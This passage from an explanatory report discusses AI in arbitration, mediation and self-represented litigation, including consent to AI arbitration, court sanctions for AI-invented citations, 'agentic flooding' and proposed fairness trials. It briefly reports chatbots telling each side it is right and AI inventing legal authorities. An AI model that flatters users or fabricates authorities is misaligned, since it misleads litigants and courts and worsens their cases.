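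The remaining safeguard is that both parties must consent to the American system; otherwise they get a traditional arbitration. Consent means most when the parties are roughly equal, as two building firms may be. The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases, in which one side usually writes the contract. A worker who has to accept AI arbitration to get a job has consented in only a limited sense. The choice would be more meaningful if parties were asked again after the dispute began, with a human arbitrator available at the same price.

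In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill that would stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The bill would keep a person responsible for the award, but a one-sided AI summary could still mislead that person.

### People who prepare their own cases with AI

AI can help unrepresented people prepare their cases, as it helped the London tenant who challenged a rent rise. But it can also invent legal authorities, which a person without legal training may not know how to check.

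Mondaq's *Specter Aviation Limited v Laprade* describes the first Quebec sanction for improper use of AI, against a man who represented himself in a dispute over an arbitration award. Mach (2026), in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*, reports that the court threw out the appeal of a man without a lawyer who blamed AI for his misleading filings. Good prose did not protect either man, and a fluent filing can even make matters worse if it leads someone to submit claims they would have been too unsure to make themselves.

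The judge in the first of these cases nevertheless wrote that courts should welcome and regulate technology that improves access to justice rather than ban it. The same point appears in the Quebec judgment on the annulled award.

Individual cases cannot show whether AI helps unrepresented people overall. Invented citations make the news when an opponent or judge catches them, while a tenant who uses a chatbot to write a clear, accurate letter usually attracts no attention. The London case is an exception because an unexpected win is also newsworthy.

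AI may also affect settlement. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers say that clients who consult AI often have unrealistic expectations and second-guess their lawyers' advice. This fits the evidence that chatbots tend to tell each side it is right. But these are lawyers' impressions of clients who have representation, and some of those clients may be right to question the advice.

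AI drafting can also benefit the stronger side. Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce* warns of "agentic flooding", in which one spouse uses automated legal demands to overwhelm the other and drive up legal fees. If each letter takes a minute to generate and an hour to answer, the spouse who can better afford to answer has the advantage. Limiting the number of letters would help.

A tribunal could measure the overall effect by offering a tested drafting tool to a randomly chosen half of unrepresented tenants, then comparing the results of everyone who was offered it with those of everyone who was not. It would need about 385 tenants in each group to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. A large deposit scheme could find that many within a few months. Recording whether tenants' submissions contained more relevant evidence, or only better prose, would help explain any improvement.

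### Outcomes by language, education and representation

None of the results from these mediation and arbitration systems compares parties by language, education or whether they had a lawyer:

| System | Results reported | Comparison made |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Preferred statements, agreement, inclusion of opinions | Majority and minority opinions |
| AI mediator in the jersey dispute | Agreements, emotions, value of settlements | Seller and buyer; AI, human and no mediator |
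| Simulated mediation | Agreements, satisfaction, risk of a lawsuit | Assigned strategies, such as competing |
| American AI arbitrator | Time and cost | AI-led and traditional arbitration |
| Crown Court assistants | None yet | None yet |

Providers could start by recording each party's first language, education and access to a lawyer, although a difference in win rates alone would not show bias.

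The American Arbitration Association could run a more direct test on closed cases. With the parties' permission, it could reword one party's statement and have the AI draft the award again. It could then ask arbitrators who had not seen the case to review either the original draft or the new one. Comparing the two drafts would show whether wording changes the AI's proposal, and comparing the arbitrators' decisions would show whether human review removes the effect.
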